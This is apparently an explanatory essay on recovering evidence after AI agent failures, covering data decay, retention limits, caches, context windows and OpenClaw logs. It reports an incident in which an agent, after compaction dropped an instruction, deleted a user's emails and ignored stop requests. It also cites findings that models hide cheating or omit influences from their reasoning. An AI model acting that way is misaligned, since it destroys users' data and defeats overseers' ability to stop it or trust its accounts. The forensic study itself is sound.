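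Deleted data can even outlast live data, because programs keep changing live files but normally can't open deleted ones. The file systems that Venema describes also divide the disk into zones and try to keep related files together, so heavy writing in one zone leaves deleted files in another untouched. Venema compares such a remnant to a fossil, because it may be incomplete but doesn't change until something destroys it. If an AI agent rewrites its memory file every day, an investigator may therefore learn more about March from a version deleted that month than from the current file.

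The half-life is only an approximation, because new files don't land at random. In *Understanding Deleted File Decay on Removable Media using Differential Analysis*, Jones, Srivastava and colleagues (2017) mention a test computer on which deleted content shrank at a nearly constant rate over several days. In *Deleted File Persistence on Digital Media*, Jones and Khan (2017) report a larger experiment on magnetic disks. They ran each of nine kinds of user activity three times on each of 12 disks, which differed in free space and fragmentation. They tracked 1,917 deleted files across the 324 runs and found that survival depends on at least the operating system, the hardware, the activity and the state of the disk. The program that manages the files can also matter, even when the file system is the same. Fairbanks and Garfinkel point out that Microsoft's software for the old FAT format changes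 only the first character of a deleted file's name, while some other software wipes the whole directory entry, including the name.

### Retention limits and full buffers

Many records disappear on schedule. A service may delete every log entry once it reaches a certain age, called the retention limit (the actual limits of AI services vary widely). If the limit is $L$, the surviving share is a step:

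$$S(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t < L \\ 0 & \text{if } t \ge L \end{cases}$$

When new data overwrites old, an investigator loses a little more evidence with each day of delay. A record under a retention limit stays intact until the limit expires and then disappears all at once, so one that looks safe may be an hour from deletion.

Other records go into a buffer of fixed size, where the newest entries replace the oldest. How far back the buffer reaches, $T$, depends on its capacity $C$ and the rate $R$ at which the system writes to it:

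$$T = \frac{C}{R}$$

A 10 GB log buffer that receives 2 GB a day holds the last five days. Suppose an agent gets stuck repeating a failed tool call and logs an error every time, raising the rate to 20 GB a day. The same buffer then holds only twelve hours. Six hours into the failure, the errors have filled 5 GB, and the other half still covers the last two and a half normal days. After twelve hours, every entry from before the failure is gone, including any that would explain how it began. Switching on more detailed logging to investigate would shorten the buffer in the same way.

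### The camera experiment

A full buffer may still hold traces of the data it has deleted. Jones and colleagues set a security camera to take a picture every few seconds until its 4 GB memory card was full, then copied the entire card. The camera kept taking pictures, deleting the oldest ones to make room as designed, while the researchers copied the card again at regular intervals. They compared the copies to follow what happened to every sector, the smallest unit that the card reads or writes. They tracked 157 of the original pictures while the camera wrote 4,401 new ones over the same space, in about 25 rounds.

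After one round, most of the old pictures had between none and about half of their data left, and a few were still whole. After all 25 rounds, some pictures had almost nothing left and the others still had about half, with none in between.

The probable reason is that the card allocates space in clusters of 64 sectors, and a new picture rarely fills its last cluster exactly. The new pictures were close to two clusters in size. A picture slightly smaller than that would overwrite nearly all of its second cluster, but a slightly larger one would extend into a third and leave most of the old data there untouched. Jones and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation but had not yet fully tested it. Picture size also changed during the experiment, because the morning light and activity produced larger files.

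In separate tests on memory cards, they modelled average survival as an exponential decline with each round of overwriting. Larger clusters preserved more. Individual pictures ended up either almost gone or half intact, so a smooth curve for the whole card would poorly predict the survival of any one picture.

### A worked example: 60 days after the failure

The assistant paid the wrong account on 10 March and deleted its working notes. Suppose the company doesn't begin a full investigation until 9 May, 60 days later. The table shows how much of each kind of trace would survive until then if the formulas held exactly. The rows for overwriting apply to the deleted notes, and the other rows apply to logs the assistant wrote on 10 March.

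| Type of loss | After 3 days | After 29 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting, half-life 12 days | 84% | 19% | 3% |
| Overwriting, half-life 17 days | 88% | 31% | 9% |
| Overwriting, half-life 19 days | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Overwriting, half-life 35 days | 94% | 56% | 30% |
| Retention limit of 30 days | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 GB buffer, 2 GB a day | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 GB buffer, 20 GB a day | 0% | 0% | 0% |

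On day 29 the log with the 30-day limit is the company's best source, and by day 31 it is empty. The deleted notes disappear gradually, and even at the shortest half-life about 3 per cent remains after 60 days, although the few scattered fragments may be unreadable.

The zero for the retention limit may not be final. If the service deletes expired entries in the ordinary way, they become deleted data on a disk and start to decay by overwriting:

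$$S(t) = 2^{-(t-L)/h} \quad \text{for } t \ge L$$

By 9 May the entries would have spent 30 days in that condition, and between 18 and 55 per cent of their contents might still be on the disk. To recover them, an investigator would need the physical disk or a complete copy of it. A company that rents its logging from a cloud provider can rarely get either, so it should treat entries as lost once they reach the limit.

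### Solid-state drives and destroyed keys

Farmer and Venema published their half-lives about two decades ago. Servers now commonly use solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory. Software inside the drive controls where data is physically stored. Jones and colleagues describe how this software spreads writes evenly so that no part wears out early, and moves data without instruction from the computer. When someone deletes a file, a feature called TRIM can prompt the drive to erase the space to prepare it for new data. The deleted contents may then vanish long before anything overwrites them.

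The decay curve for a solid-state drive is closer to the sudden drop at a retention limit than to a half-life, but an outsider doesn't know when the drop will come. Manufacturers generally don't publish how their drives work. TRIM also often fails to work as designed, which leaves more to recover than an examiner might expect. Jones and Khan left solid-state drives for future work. The 17-day half-life comes from a different kind of machine, so applying it to a solid-state drive could give a wrong answer, as the formula for bodies did in the Cape Town winter.

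Encrypted data can be lost without being altered or erased, because reading it requires a key, a secret number that is often only 32 bytes long. If an administrator or an automatic process destroys the only copy of the key, every file that depends on it becomes unreadable at once, including the backups. Some storage systems delete data this way on purpose, because destroying one key is quicker than overwriting thousands of disks. Every encrypted block may still be in place afterwards, so counting blocks would put survival at 100 per cent even though nobody can read the data. A company that orders its staff to preserve the logs therefore has to preserve the keys as well.

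Destroying an encryption key doesn't remove unencrypted copies made while the key was in use. Venema created an encrypted folder on a Windows XP computer, downloaded a 350 kB text file into it, and confirmed that no readable text had reached the disk. After logging off, he searched a saved copy of the computer's memory and found 99.6 per cent of the text undamaged. The system had kept a readable copy in memory for speed, and logging off had not cleared it.

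### Three assumptions behind the comparison

Treating data loss as decomposition assumes that the loss is regular. Some digital loss is far more regular than the decay of a body. A retention limit takes effect on the same day for every record, provided that the deletion job runs. Overwriting is regular mainly in the aggregate, as with the camera. For bodies, researchers disagree about how much of the pattern of decay is explained by temperature, and Lanzinger and colleagues cite estimates from 25 to 94 per cent.

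The second assumption, that experiments can measure the rate of decay, holds better for computers than for bodies. William Bass's mistake over the man in the cast-iron coffin helped persuade him to found the first outdoor facility for studying human decomposition, in Tennessee in 1980. There are now 12 such facilities, but Weisensee and Atwell still complain of small and highly varied samples. Donors differ, and a researcher can't repeat the same decomposition. A computer scientist can restore a disk to its exact starting state and try again, which is how Jones and Khan completed 324 runs. A company that runs an AI service can rehearse a failure on its own servers and see what is left after a month, but it can't do that inside the systems of the provider that hosts the model.

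Decay rates do not carry over well from one setting to another, for bodies or for disks. *Redefining postmortem interval estimation* (Teixeira, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) lists this as the main drawback of the degree-day method. Farmer and Venema studied only three machines, and the longest half-life they found was nearly three times the shortest. Fairbanks and Garfinkel thought the causes of data decay were too many and too poorly understood for anyone to give general figures.

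Degree days do suggest a possible improvement. Anthropologists count accumulated warmth because warmth drives decomposition more directly than the calendar does. What drives overwriting is new data, so an investigator could count gigabytes written instead of days. If $W$ is the amount written since the deletion and $H$ is the amount that destroys half of the deleted data, then

$$S = 2^{-W/H}$$

If every 100 GB written to a machine destroys half of the remaining deleted data, a busy week that writes 200 GB leaves 25 per cent, and a quiet week that writes 20 GB leaves 87 per cent. The memory-card tests already used this kind of scale, counting rounds of overwriting instead of days. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a scale would bring Farmer and Venema's four figures closer together. It would probably help without making the rates universal, because cluster size, zones and free space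 would still differ between machines, as rain and insects do between seasons.

A retention limit is an exception, because an investigator can look it up instead of estimating it. If two services both delete logs after 30 days, the same decay curve applies to both. The investigator only has to check whether the deletion happened on time.

### Where files differ from bodies

A digital file can have perfect copies. A cast of a bone loses the bone's chemistry, but a copied log contains exactly the same characters as the original, and matching hashes can confirm it. An investigator who copies a file on the first day has stopped its decay for good, whatever later happens to the original. (Whether the copy will still make sense once the system around it has changed is another matter.)

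There may also be several copies from the start, each with its own lifetime. The record of a payment might exist in the assistant's log, a nightly backup and the bank's system. If copy $i$ survives with probability $S_i$, and the copies are lost independently, the chance that at least one survives is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - S_i)$$

Two deleted copies that each have an 11 per cent chance of surviving give a combined chance of about 21 per cent. A third copy in a backup with a 90-day limit raises that to 100 per cent on day 60. This calculation makes the strong assumption that each copy is lost independently. One command may delete every copy, and if they all depend on the same encryption key, destroying it makes them all unreadable. Jones and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud storage which found that deleted data may survive in several places at once, but that frequent writing there also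 destroys it or casts doubt on its integrity.

People choose many of the causes of digital loss and can reverse those choices. An administrator can stop expiry completely by suspending automatic deletion, which is known as placing a hold. Nothing comparable exists for a body, which can keep decomposing even in refrigeration. Lanzinger and colleagues studied 135 bodies that were refrigerated for an average of 6.6 days between discovery and autopsy. The coolers were set to about 6 °C, but only 31 of the 94 bodies with continuous temperature readings ever got that cold. A hold, however, doesn't prevent new data from overwriting records that the system has already deleted.

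A body also carries a rough clock, in its tissues and in the insects that colonise it. A file has none, so an investigator has to date it from timestamps and other records. The nearest thing to a clock is the damage to deleted data. If a share $S$ is left, the formula for overwriting can be turned round to give the time since deletion:

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{1}{S}$$

If a quarter of a deleted file remains, two half-lives have passed. The deletion happened 24 days ago if the half-life is 12 days, and 70 days ago if it is 35 days. Without measurements from the same machine, that range is too wide to connect the deletion to a failure on a particular day. If the file behaves like the camera's pictures, which stayed at about half after 25 rounds, the calculation can't date the deletion at all. Jones and Khan raise the possibility of dating deletions with a model but do not offer one.

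The comparison with a dead body is weakest when the failed system is still running. A company may keep its assistant online because customers depend on it, and each new request adds entries to the buffers and writes over deleted files. The busier the service is, the faster the evidence disappears. The investigator can measure this rate directly while the system runs. If a 10 GB buffer is receiving 20 GB a day and the failure began nine hours ago, the last entries from before the failure will be gone in three hours. Shutting the system down would stop the overwriting, but it would also destroy whatever exists only in working memory.

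## Traces in working memory: caches and the context window

Working memory can hold two records of the model's input. One is the key-value cache, on the server that runs the model, and the other is the context window, which the agent software rebuilds for each request. Both can disappear even while the system is running.

### How a server fills and empties its cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the server calculates arrays of numbers called keys and values and stores them in the key-value cache, because the model uses them each time it processes a later token. *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes this process in the documentation for vLLM, a popular open-source serving program.

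When vLLM starts, it divides the cache memory into blocks, each with room for a fixed number of tokens (commonly 16). It labels each full block with a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's label, so the label depends on all the text up to the end of that block. For each new request, vLLM reuses any blocks whose labels match the beginning of the prompt and takes any others it needs from the front of a queue of free blocks. When the request ends, its blocks join the back of the queue, starting with the one that holds the end of the text. They keep their contents and labels, so other requests can still reuse them until they reach the front and vLLM assigns their space to new text.

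The documentation gives an example with ten blocks of four tokens each. Request A fills four blocks and starts a fifth. Request B begins with the same ten tokens but can share only two blocks, because its third block differs halfway through. After both have ended, request C arrives with 29 tokens, the first 12 identical to A's. It reuses three blocks and takes five from the queue, including the two that held the end of A, so only the beginning that A shared with C remains.

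vLLM frees the end of a text first on purpose, because other requests are less likely to repeat it. For an investigator this is the wrong way round. The shared beginning is usually the system prompt, which the company probably has on file, and the end is where the failure happened.

Removing a label doesn't erase the cached values, and the documentation doesn't mention wiping them. In the example, C's last block receives only one new token at first, so the values of three old tokens may remain there until the model's reply overwrites them. The security camera's memory card probably kept parts of old pictures for a similar reason. But a 16-token block could keep the values of at most 15 old tokens this way, and only briefly.

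How long a block lasts depends on traffic. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, studied requests to Alibaba's cloud service. They suppose that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of accelerator, handles five requests a second, and that each request takes up 0.32 per cent of the available memory on average. The memory then fills in about a minute:

$$T = \frac{1}{5 \times 0.0032} \approx 62 \text{ seconds}$$

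Older blocks may then move to the server's main memory, and the server drops them when that is full too. Wang and colleagues also report that 90 per cent of blocks were not used again after 612 seconds in a chat service and after 0.3 seconds in a service for business software. Those figures measure how long a block stays useful, but a quiet server may keep an unused block much longer, and a busy one may evict a block that a user still needs.

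Serving systems increasingly move older blocks to solid-state drives and remote storage, which could give an investigator more time. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) used records of real and test traffic from 11 sources to calculate what such stores would hold. If the store discarded blocks after five idle minutes, sessions that had already ended would occupy 51 per cent of the space in one chat service, averaged over time, but only 4 per cent in a set of coding sessions. Chen and colleagues regard this as waste and propose signalling the end of each session so that the store can clear that session's private blocks at once. That would make better use of storage but also remove most of what a failed session had left there.

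### What the cache could show

Even an intact cache contains no readable text. According to OpenAI's guide, the cache stores the key and value arrays, "not the tokens themselves". An investigator who suspects that the model received a particular text could compute that text's hashes and look for them among the labels. A match would be strong evidence that the server had processed exactly that text. But the investigator would have to know the settings, because vLLM's default method can produce different hashes under different software versions, and a customer can add a private value, called a salt, that changes the hashes to stop others from sharing cached blocks.

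A match may also help identify the user. Wang and colleagues found that requests rarely reused blocks from other users' requests, apparently because users write their own system prompts. A long match therefore probably comes from the same user, unless the text is a common template.

A copy of the cache takes up a lot of space. Chen and colleagues base their calculations on a fairly small model with 8 billion weights, in which each token takes up 144 KiB of cache. At that rate, a context of 100,000 tokens needs nearly 15 GB, while the text itself would take up roughly half a megabyte, so it is better to save the text when there is a choice.

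The cache might occasionally be part of the failure. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user suspected the cache because a slight change to the system prompt stopped their model from repeating itself. This is weak evidence, since the change also gave the model a different prompt. According to vLLM's documentation, caching doesn't change outputs. Restarting the server would clear any faulty cache block before anyone could examine it.

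### Prompt caching as a commercial service

Providers sell reuse of this cache as "prompt caching" and publish its prices and lifetimes. DeepInfra's *Prompt cache retention* distinguishes ordinary reuse, which works only if the entry is still cached, from paid retention, which guarantees that the entry stays cached for five minutes or an hour.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of five minutes for a cache entry, restarted each time a request uses the entry, and an optional lifetime of one hour at a higher price. The time runs from the start of the request, so under the default a reply that takes four minutes leaves about one minute. Under its zero-data-retention terms, which exclude some models, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or outputs, but it holds the cached arrays and hashes in memory for the stated lifetime and deletes them promptly afterwards.

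Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says that Azure typically clears cache entries for OpenAI's models after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and always within an hour of the last use. An extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours by moving data to storage attached to the GPU. *API prompt caching*, OpenAI's original announcement of its own service, gave the same 5-to-10-minute and one-hour limits, but lifetimes now vary by model. In *How long does Cursor's prompt cache persist before expiring?*, a forum thread about the Cursor code editor, a user reads OpenAI's documentation as giving 30 minutes for GPT-5.6, without the 24-hour option.

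A customer can't download a provider's cache but might be able to test whether it holds a particular prompt. OpenAI's responses report how many of a prompt's tokens came from the cache; the announcement gives an example of 1,920 out of 2,006. Suppose the company whose assistant paid the wrong account at 14:02 reconstructs the prompt and submits it again before the entry expires. If nearly all the tokens come from the cache, the reconstruction matches the original for at least that many tokens. A low count would prove little, because the original entry may no longer exist. The company's own request may also write a new entry, so a match on a later attempt may come from that request instead of the original prompt. This use of the cache is untested.

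Saved counts of cached tokens can be useful long after the cache has expired. If the count falls sharply between two requests a minute apart, one possible reason is a change near the beginning of the context, such as an edited system prompt.

### How software assembles a context

The context window starts as text, images and other input that people can examine, so a copy of it would be far more useful than the cache. For Anthropic's models, the cached part of a prompt contains tool definitions, the system prompt and messages, in that order. Tool results and retrieved passages join the user's words as the session goes on. The provider can also add context, such as the hidden system message that OpenAI's guide mentions.

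Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw inserts a long-term memory file into the system prompt and has standing instructions for the agent to read the two most recent daily memory files at the start of a session.

CLAUDE.md is a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, edits to this file don't apply mid-session, so an investigator who opened it after such an edit would read instructions that the model had not yet received.

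OpenClaw doesn't save the assembled context. It sometimes keeps a report listing the files it inserted and their lengths, but Gruber and Hilgert found that this report may be missing or may describe only the latest state. The report also omits the full tool descriptions that the model received.

A likely reason for not saving every context is repetition, since each request in a conversation usually contains the earlier ones. If each of $n$ turns adds $a$ tokens, saving every context in full takes

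$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, compared with $an$ for saving each piece once. For 50 turns of 1,000 tokens, that is 1,275,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Real coding sessions are just as repetitive. In one set with an average of 47 turns, Chen and colleagues calculated that 98 per cent of the blocks the model read could have come from the cache. Software could avoid the duplication by saving each piece once, along with a list of the pieces in each request and their order.

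### The summary and the deleted inbox

A context window has a maximum size, so agent software summarises the older part of a long session. This step, called compaction, can remove an instruction while the agent is still working.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her email inbox. Willison (2026) quotes her account. She told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction when that happened. It then began deleting. The screenshots show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". She reportedly had to terminate it from the computer that hosted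 it (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026).

These reports depend on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete. Yue was unsure of part of the explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones, which may not have reached the model in time because OpenClaw can queue messages while a session is busy.

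The transcript on Yue's computer could settle much of this. Compaction changes what the model receives next, but the earlier messages may still be on disk in full, before the entry that marks the compaction. An investigator could compare her instruction with the summary and check when the deletions began. If the summary omitted the instruction and the deletions came afterwards, that would strongly support her explanation. If the summary included it, something else must have caused the deletions.

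Without the transcript, an investigator would have only the summary, which may omit the exact wording, who said what, and in what order. The cache entries for the old conversation would soon expire too, because requests sent after compaction match only its unchanged beginning and don't renew the rest.

According to TechBriefly, the agent acknowledged after the deletions that it had violated Yue's instructions, and it wrote a rule into its memory against bulk email operations without approval. Anyone who later read that memory without checking the date could wrongly conclude that the rule was already there when the agent made the deletions.

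### Rebuilding models from memory images

A memory image is a copy of a computer's working memory at one moment. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) showed that an investigator can rebuild an entire model from such images. Its tool, AiP, works from images of both main memory and GPU memory. It finds the program object that represents the model and follows its links to each layer. Those links show where each layer's weights begin and end in GPU memory, which otherwise looks like a continuous run of numbers. AiP then loads the recovered model into a new process for testing.

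The team tested AiP on 30 models, built from five designs in three versions each of the programming frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. They took the memory images 10 to 120 seconds after each model had run. AiP recovered every weight from all 30, and the rebuilt models were exactly as accurate as the originals. Recovery took from just over a minute to about six hours.

AiP was meant for models that keep learning after deployment, such as a car's traffic-sign reader, because there may be no stored copy of the version that failed. In one test, researchers took memory images of two such models every five minutes and began feeding them poisoned training images partway through. The copies rebuilt from memory reproduced the resulting fault at each stage.

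This success has limited relevance to today's large language models. The largest model tested had about 95 million weights, whereas current models often have billions, commonly spread over several GPUs. Most deployed language models also don't learn from use, so the provider's stored checkpoint should contain the same weights as the running model.

A follow-up tool, ZEN, also recovers the code that implements the model. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 21 models, including the language model Llama 3. ZEN matched each to the public model it was based on, even after heavy customisation, which could help an investigator identify an unknown model found on a company's own server. Both tools need an image of a running system, and memory encryption or a secure enclave (a protected region of memory) can prevent investigators from getting one.

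Neither tool is designed to recover a conversation. AiP can extract the input to the model's first layer, such as the pixels of an image, but its tests did not include any large language models.

Data left behind in GPU memory has been studied less. Oygenblik and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no earlier research had recovered program objects from it. In their memory images, their tool AiP had to reject between 8 and 849 leftover arrays for each TensorFlow model. These arrays had a plausible size and shape, but their links were broken or they were no longer in use. AiP found none for PyTorch models. The amount left behind therefore depends heavily on the software, and an examiner who mistook a leftover array for a live one could rebuild the wrong model.

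### What investigators can collect afterwards

A company that runs the model on its own server can image the memory before stopping the process. A customer of a hosted model has to ask the provider, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing such evidence. An image of a shared server could also expose other customers' data.

| Trace | Available after the failure? | Preparation needed |
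|---|---|---|
| Cache on the company's own server | Until the server reuses the space or restarts | A tested way to image main and GPU memory |
| Provider's prompt cache | Only to the provider, from minutes up to 24 hours | An agreement with the provider to preserve it |
| Number of cached tokens | Yes, if the software saved it | Logging of the usage data in each response |
| Complete context of a request | Usually only in part, from other records | Recording of each request as the software sends it |
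| Text replaced by a summary | Often, from the transcript | A transcript that keeps the earlier messages |
| Weights and code in memory | While the process is running | A complete memory image, without encryption |

The complete context is the most useful of these traces to record in advance. The agent software can save each request just before sending it, but the copy won't include any hidden text the provider adds. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already acknowledges that companies can't rely only on reconstructing information about an incident afterwards.

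## Logs, transcripts and agent memory

Once the contents of working memory are lost, investigators depend on what the software wrote to disk. Gruber and Hilgert catalogued those records for OpenClaw from their before-and-after disk images. They installed version 2026.2.2-3 on Debian Linux, set it up and held a range of conversations with the agent. They didn't examine working memory or network traffic, so their catalogue covers only what an investigator could later find on the disk.

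### What OpenClaw writes to disk

Nearly everything is in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sort the contents into five groups by what each can show about the agent.

| Group | Question for the investigator | Main traces in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the model arrive at its decision? | Reasoning and changes of model, both in the session transcripts |
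| Identity and configuration | What was the agent set up to be and able to do? | Configuration file and backups, persona files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information had it accumulated? | Long-term memory file, daily notes, user profile, search index |
| Communication | Who exchanged messages with it, and what could they see? | Messages in the transcripts, channel settings, incoming media |
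| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs and their histories, register of subagents |

The five groups are nicknamed the brain, the DNA, the memory, the ears and mouth, and the hands. The divisions between them are loose, because a single transcript contains direct evidence for three groups and indirect evidence for the other two.

A transcript also contains more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the text that the model marks as final and leaves out the reasoning and the details of tool calls. With others, it doesn't enforce this filter. Someone reading the transcript may find a clear warning in the reasoning and wonder why the user ignored it, when the user never received it.

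The agent can act without a recent user request. OpenClaw keeps its job schedule in one file and each job's run history in another, so an investigator can identify actions that didn't follow a user message. Some jobs run in the main session and appear in its transcript, but a search there would miss jobs that run in their own sessions. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action by whether the user asked for it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it independently, or the evidence is inconclusive.

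When they checked the groups against the inventories for two related systems, every AI-related trace fitted into a group, but the groups for reasoning and actions were empty or nearly empty for both systems. That was expected for ChatGPT's mobile app, because it has no agent and the model probably runs entirely on OpenAI's servers. AutoGen is an agent framework, but Walker's team used standard methods for disk, memory and network evidence and didn't look specifically for reasoning or structured records of actions. AutoGen's developers had also deprecated its runtime logging. An empty group in a forensic report may therefore mean that nobody looked for that evidence or that the software didn't record it, and neither is evidence that someone deleted anything.

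### How long OpenClaw keeps its records

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, a limit fixed in its code. It does this only when its logging component starts, early in the program's start-up, or when someone changes the logging configuration. A copy that has run without interruption for two weeks may therefore still have two weeks of logs, and restarting it would delete nearly all of them.

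Many people first try restarting a misbehaving program. If the assistant that paid the wrong account on 10 March ran on OpenClaw, restarting it on 12 March would delete the log of the payment. Turning on more detailed logging to study the fault could also delete it, because that changes the logging configuration. Many Linux machines also empty the temporary directory, where the logs are, when they reboot.

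The register of subagents can be even shorter-lived. The default limit of 60 minutes runs from the start of a subagent's task, so the entry for a 50-minute task may last only ten minutes after the task ends. The subagent's own transcript often stays on the disk, however. An investigator can find the right file by using the new session's identifier, which appears in the main agent's transcript as part of the tool call that started the subagent.

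Session transcripts last much longer. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but leaves the full transcript in the same folder, adding the word "deleted" and the date and time of deletion to the file name. An investigator who relies on the index will miss it.

The worst gap is the system prompt, which OpenClaw doesn't reliably keep. An investigator can approximate it from the persona and memory files, a snapshot of the agent's skills (written instructions for particular tasks) in the session index, and the runtime log, which lists the tools offered to the model. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript also suggests that someone altered the transcript. A restart may delete the log after a day, and the investigator then loses both the tool list and this check.

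Gruber and Hilgert didn't test how well these records last over long periods. Over months of ordinary use, updates, full disks and manual cleanup might remove transcripts that the program itself would keep. OpenClaw was also changing quickly while they studied it, so another version may have different limits. An investigator can use the version number in the configuration backups to find the matching source code.

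### Memory that changes after the failure

An agent's memory can lose its value as evidence even if no files are deleted, because the agent revises its notes to keep them current. Each revision can overwrite text that the model received earlier, so a file collected months after a failure may be complete and readable but no longer show what the model received at the time.

Suppose the assistant's memory listed the wrong account number for a supplier on 10 March, and the assistant corrected it two days later after a complaint. An investigator who opens the file on 9 May finds the right number and wrongly concludes that the assistant had the correct information on 10 March and ignored it. Although nothing in the file is false or damaged, it does more harm than a missing file, which would have left the question open.

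OpenClaw's memory files differ in how much they preserve. The agent adds to its daily notes without changing earlier entries, so an investigator can read the notes from before the failure and set the later ones aside. But the agent revises its user profile, which includes details such as current projects and preferences, as it learns more.

Investigators can sometimes recover an earlier version of a file from the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert point out that when the agent reads, writes or edits a file with its own tools, the transcript records the operation and its content. An investigator can start from the last full copy in the transcript, apply the later edits in order, and stop at the time of the failure. This method misses any change that a person made directly in a text editor. To check for such changes, the investigator can apply the remaining edits up to the present and compare the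 result with the file on the disk. A mismatch would show that someone or something changed the file outside the agent's tools, but not when.

Backups help if they are frequent enough. If a version of the file existed for $d$ hours and a backup runs every $b$ hours, at times unrelated to the edits, the chance that a backup caught that version is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{b}\right)$$

A false note that lasted three hours has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in a nightly backup.

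The result of searching a retrieval store depends on every document in it. To search by meaning, the software converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Suppose it puts the three closest passages into the model's context, and on 10 March a warning about changed bank details ranks third. A week later a colleague adds two documents about payments, and both rank above the warning. The warning is still in the store, unchanged, but the same search now leaves it out. An investigator who repeated the search in May would wrongly conclude that the model had never received the warning.

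Pustozerova and colleagues recommend treating sources differently depending on who can change them. If a source has version numbers, recording the number is enough. If it has none, or if the agent can write to it, the system should record its full content. They also recommend recording the origin of everything the system retrieves and logging reads and writes to memory, to help expose tampering. Copying a large store in full for every request would be impractical. Saving only the few passages that went into the context would take far less storage and settle the dispute over the bank warning.

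### Reasoning that only the provider has

A transcript that includes the model's reasoning seems to give investigators an explanation of the decision written at the time, which they never get from most software. OpenClaw can save only what the provider sends, however, and only some models return their reasoning in full. According to Gruber and Hilgert, the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini instead return a summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning that the customer can store but can't read. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative and thorough. But even a good summary can omit the detail that matters, as the compaction summary may have omitted Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox.

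A model's full reasoning would still be imperfect evidence. Gruber and Hilgert cite tests in which models often failed to mention hints that had shaped their answers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a finding that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. The record of a tool call is more reliable evidence, because the software acted on the call whatever the model's reasons were.

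There is no known way to read the encrypted version without the provider's help, but it is still worth saving because the provider can presumably decrypt it. If the customer's software discarded the encrypted version and the provider kept no copy of the full reasoning, the reasoning cannot be recovered.

### Sampling and truncation

Other records are incomplete from the start because detailed logging costs money. A busy service may save full records of only a sample of its sessions. If it records a random share $p$ of them, and a fault affects $k$ sessions, the chance that at least one faulty session is on record is

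$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a system keeps detailed records of a random 5 per cent of sessions, a single wrong payment has a 95 per cent chance of leaving no detailed record, but a fault that recurs in 45 sessions has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Investigators can also use the sample to estimate the total number of faulty sessions. Six in the sample suggest about 120 altogether, with a standard error of nearly 50.

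If the logging software samples each step of an agent's work separately, at 5 per cent, it records on average one step of a 20-step session. That is enough to measure response times but not to reconstruct how the agent got from a user's request to a payment. Some systems keep every session that ends in an error and sample the rest. This captures crashes, but AI failures often don't register as errors. For example, a payment to the wrong account goes through without any technical fault.

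Truncation means cutting off an entry that exceeds a maximum length. Suppose a log keeps the first 4,000 characters of each tool result, and an agent reads a 30,000-character web page with a hidden instruction near the end. The log then contains the harmless opening of the page, followed by the agent's strange behaviour. A reader could easily blame the model for acting unprompted. Truncation removes only the ends of long entries, so an investigator can't correct for it by scaling up, as they could with a random sample. If the log also recorded the original length and a hash of the full text, an investigator would know that text was missing and could test whether a copy of the page from elsewhere matched what the agent read.

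A complete log can also fail to record what an action meant. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a click on a certain region of a web page. The useful fact is that the region held an "approve" button. Once the site changes its layout, the coordinates are still accurate but no longer show what was clicked.

### What providers keep

When a company uses a hosted model, the provider may have the only other copy of the company's prompts and outputs. How long that copy lasts depends on the contract. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Providers revise these terms, so investigators need the version that applied to the account on the day of the failure.

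OpenAI and Anthropic also offered zero-retention agreements to approved customers, except for data the law required them to store. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under such an agreement. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. This is less convincing for accidents, because a well-vetted company's agent can still pay the wrong account. The agreement covers only the provider's copy, so the customer can still save its own requests and responses, and that log may be the only one.

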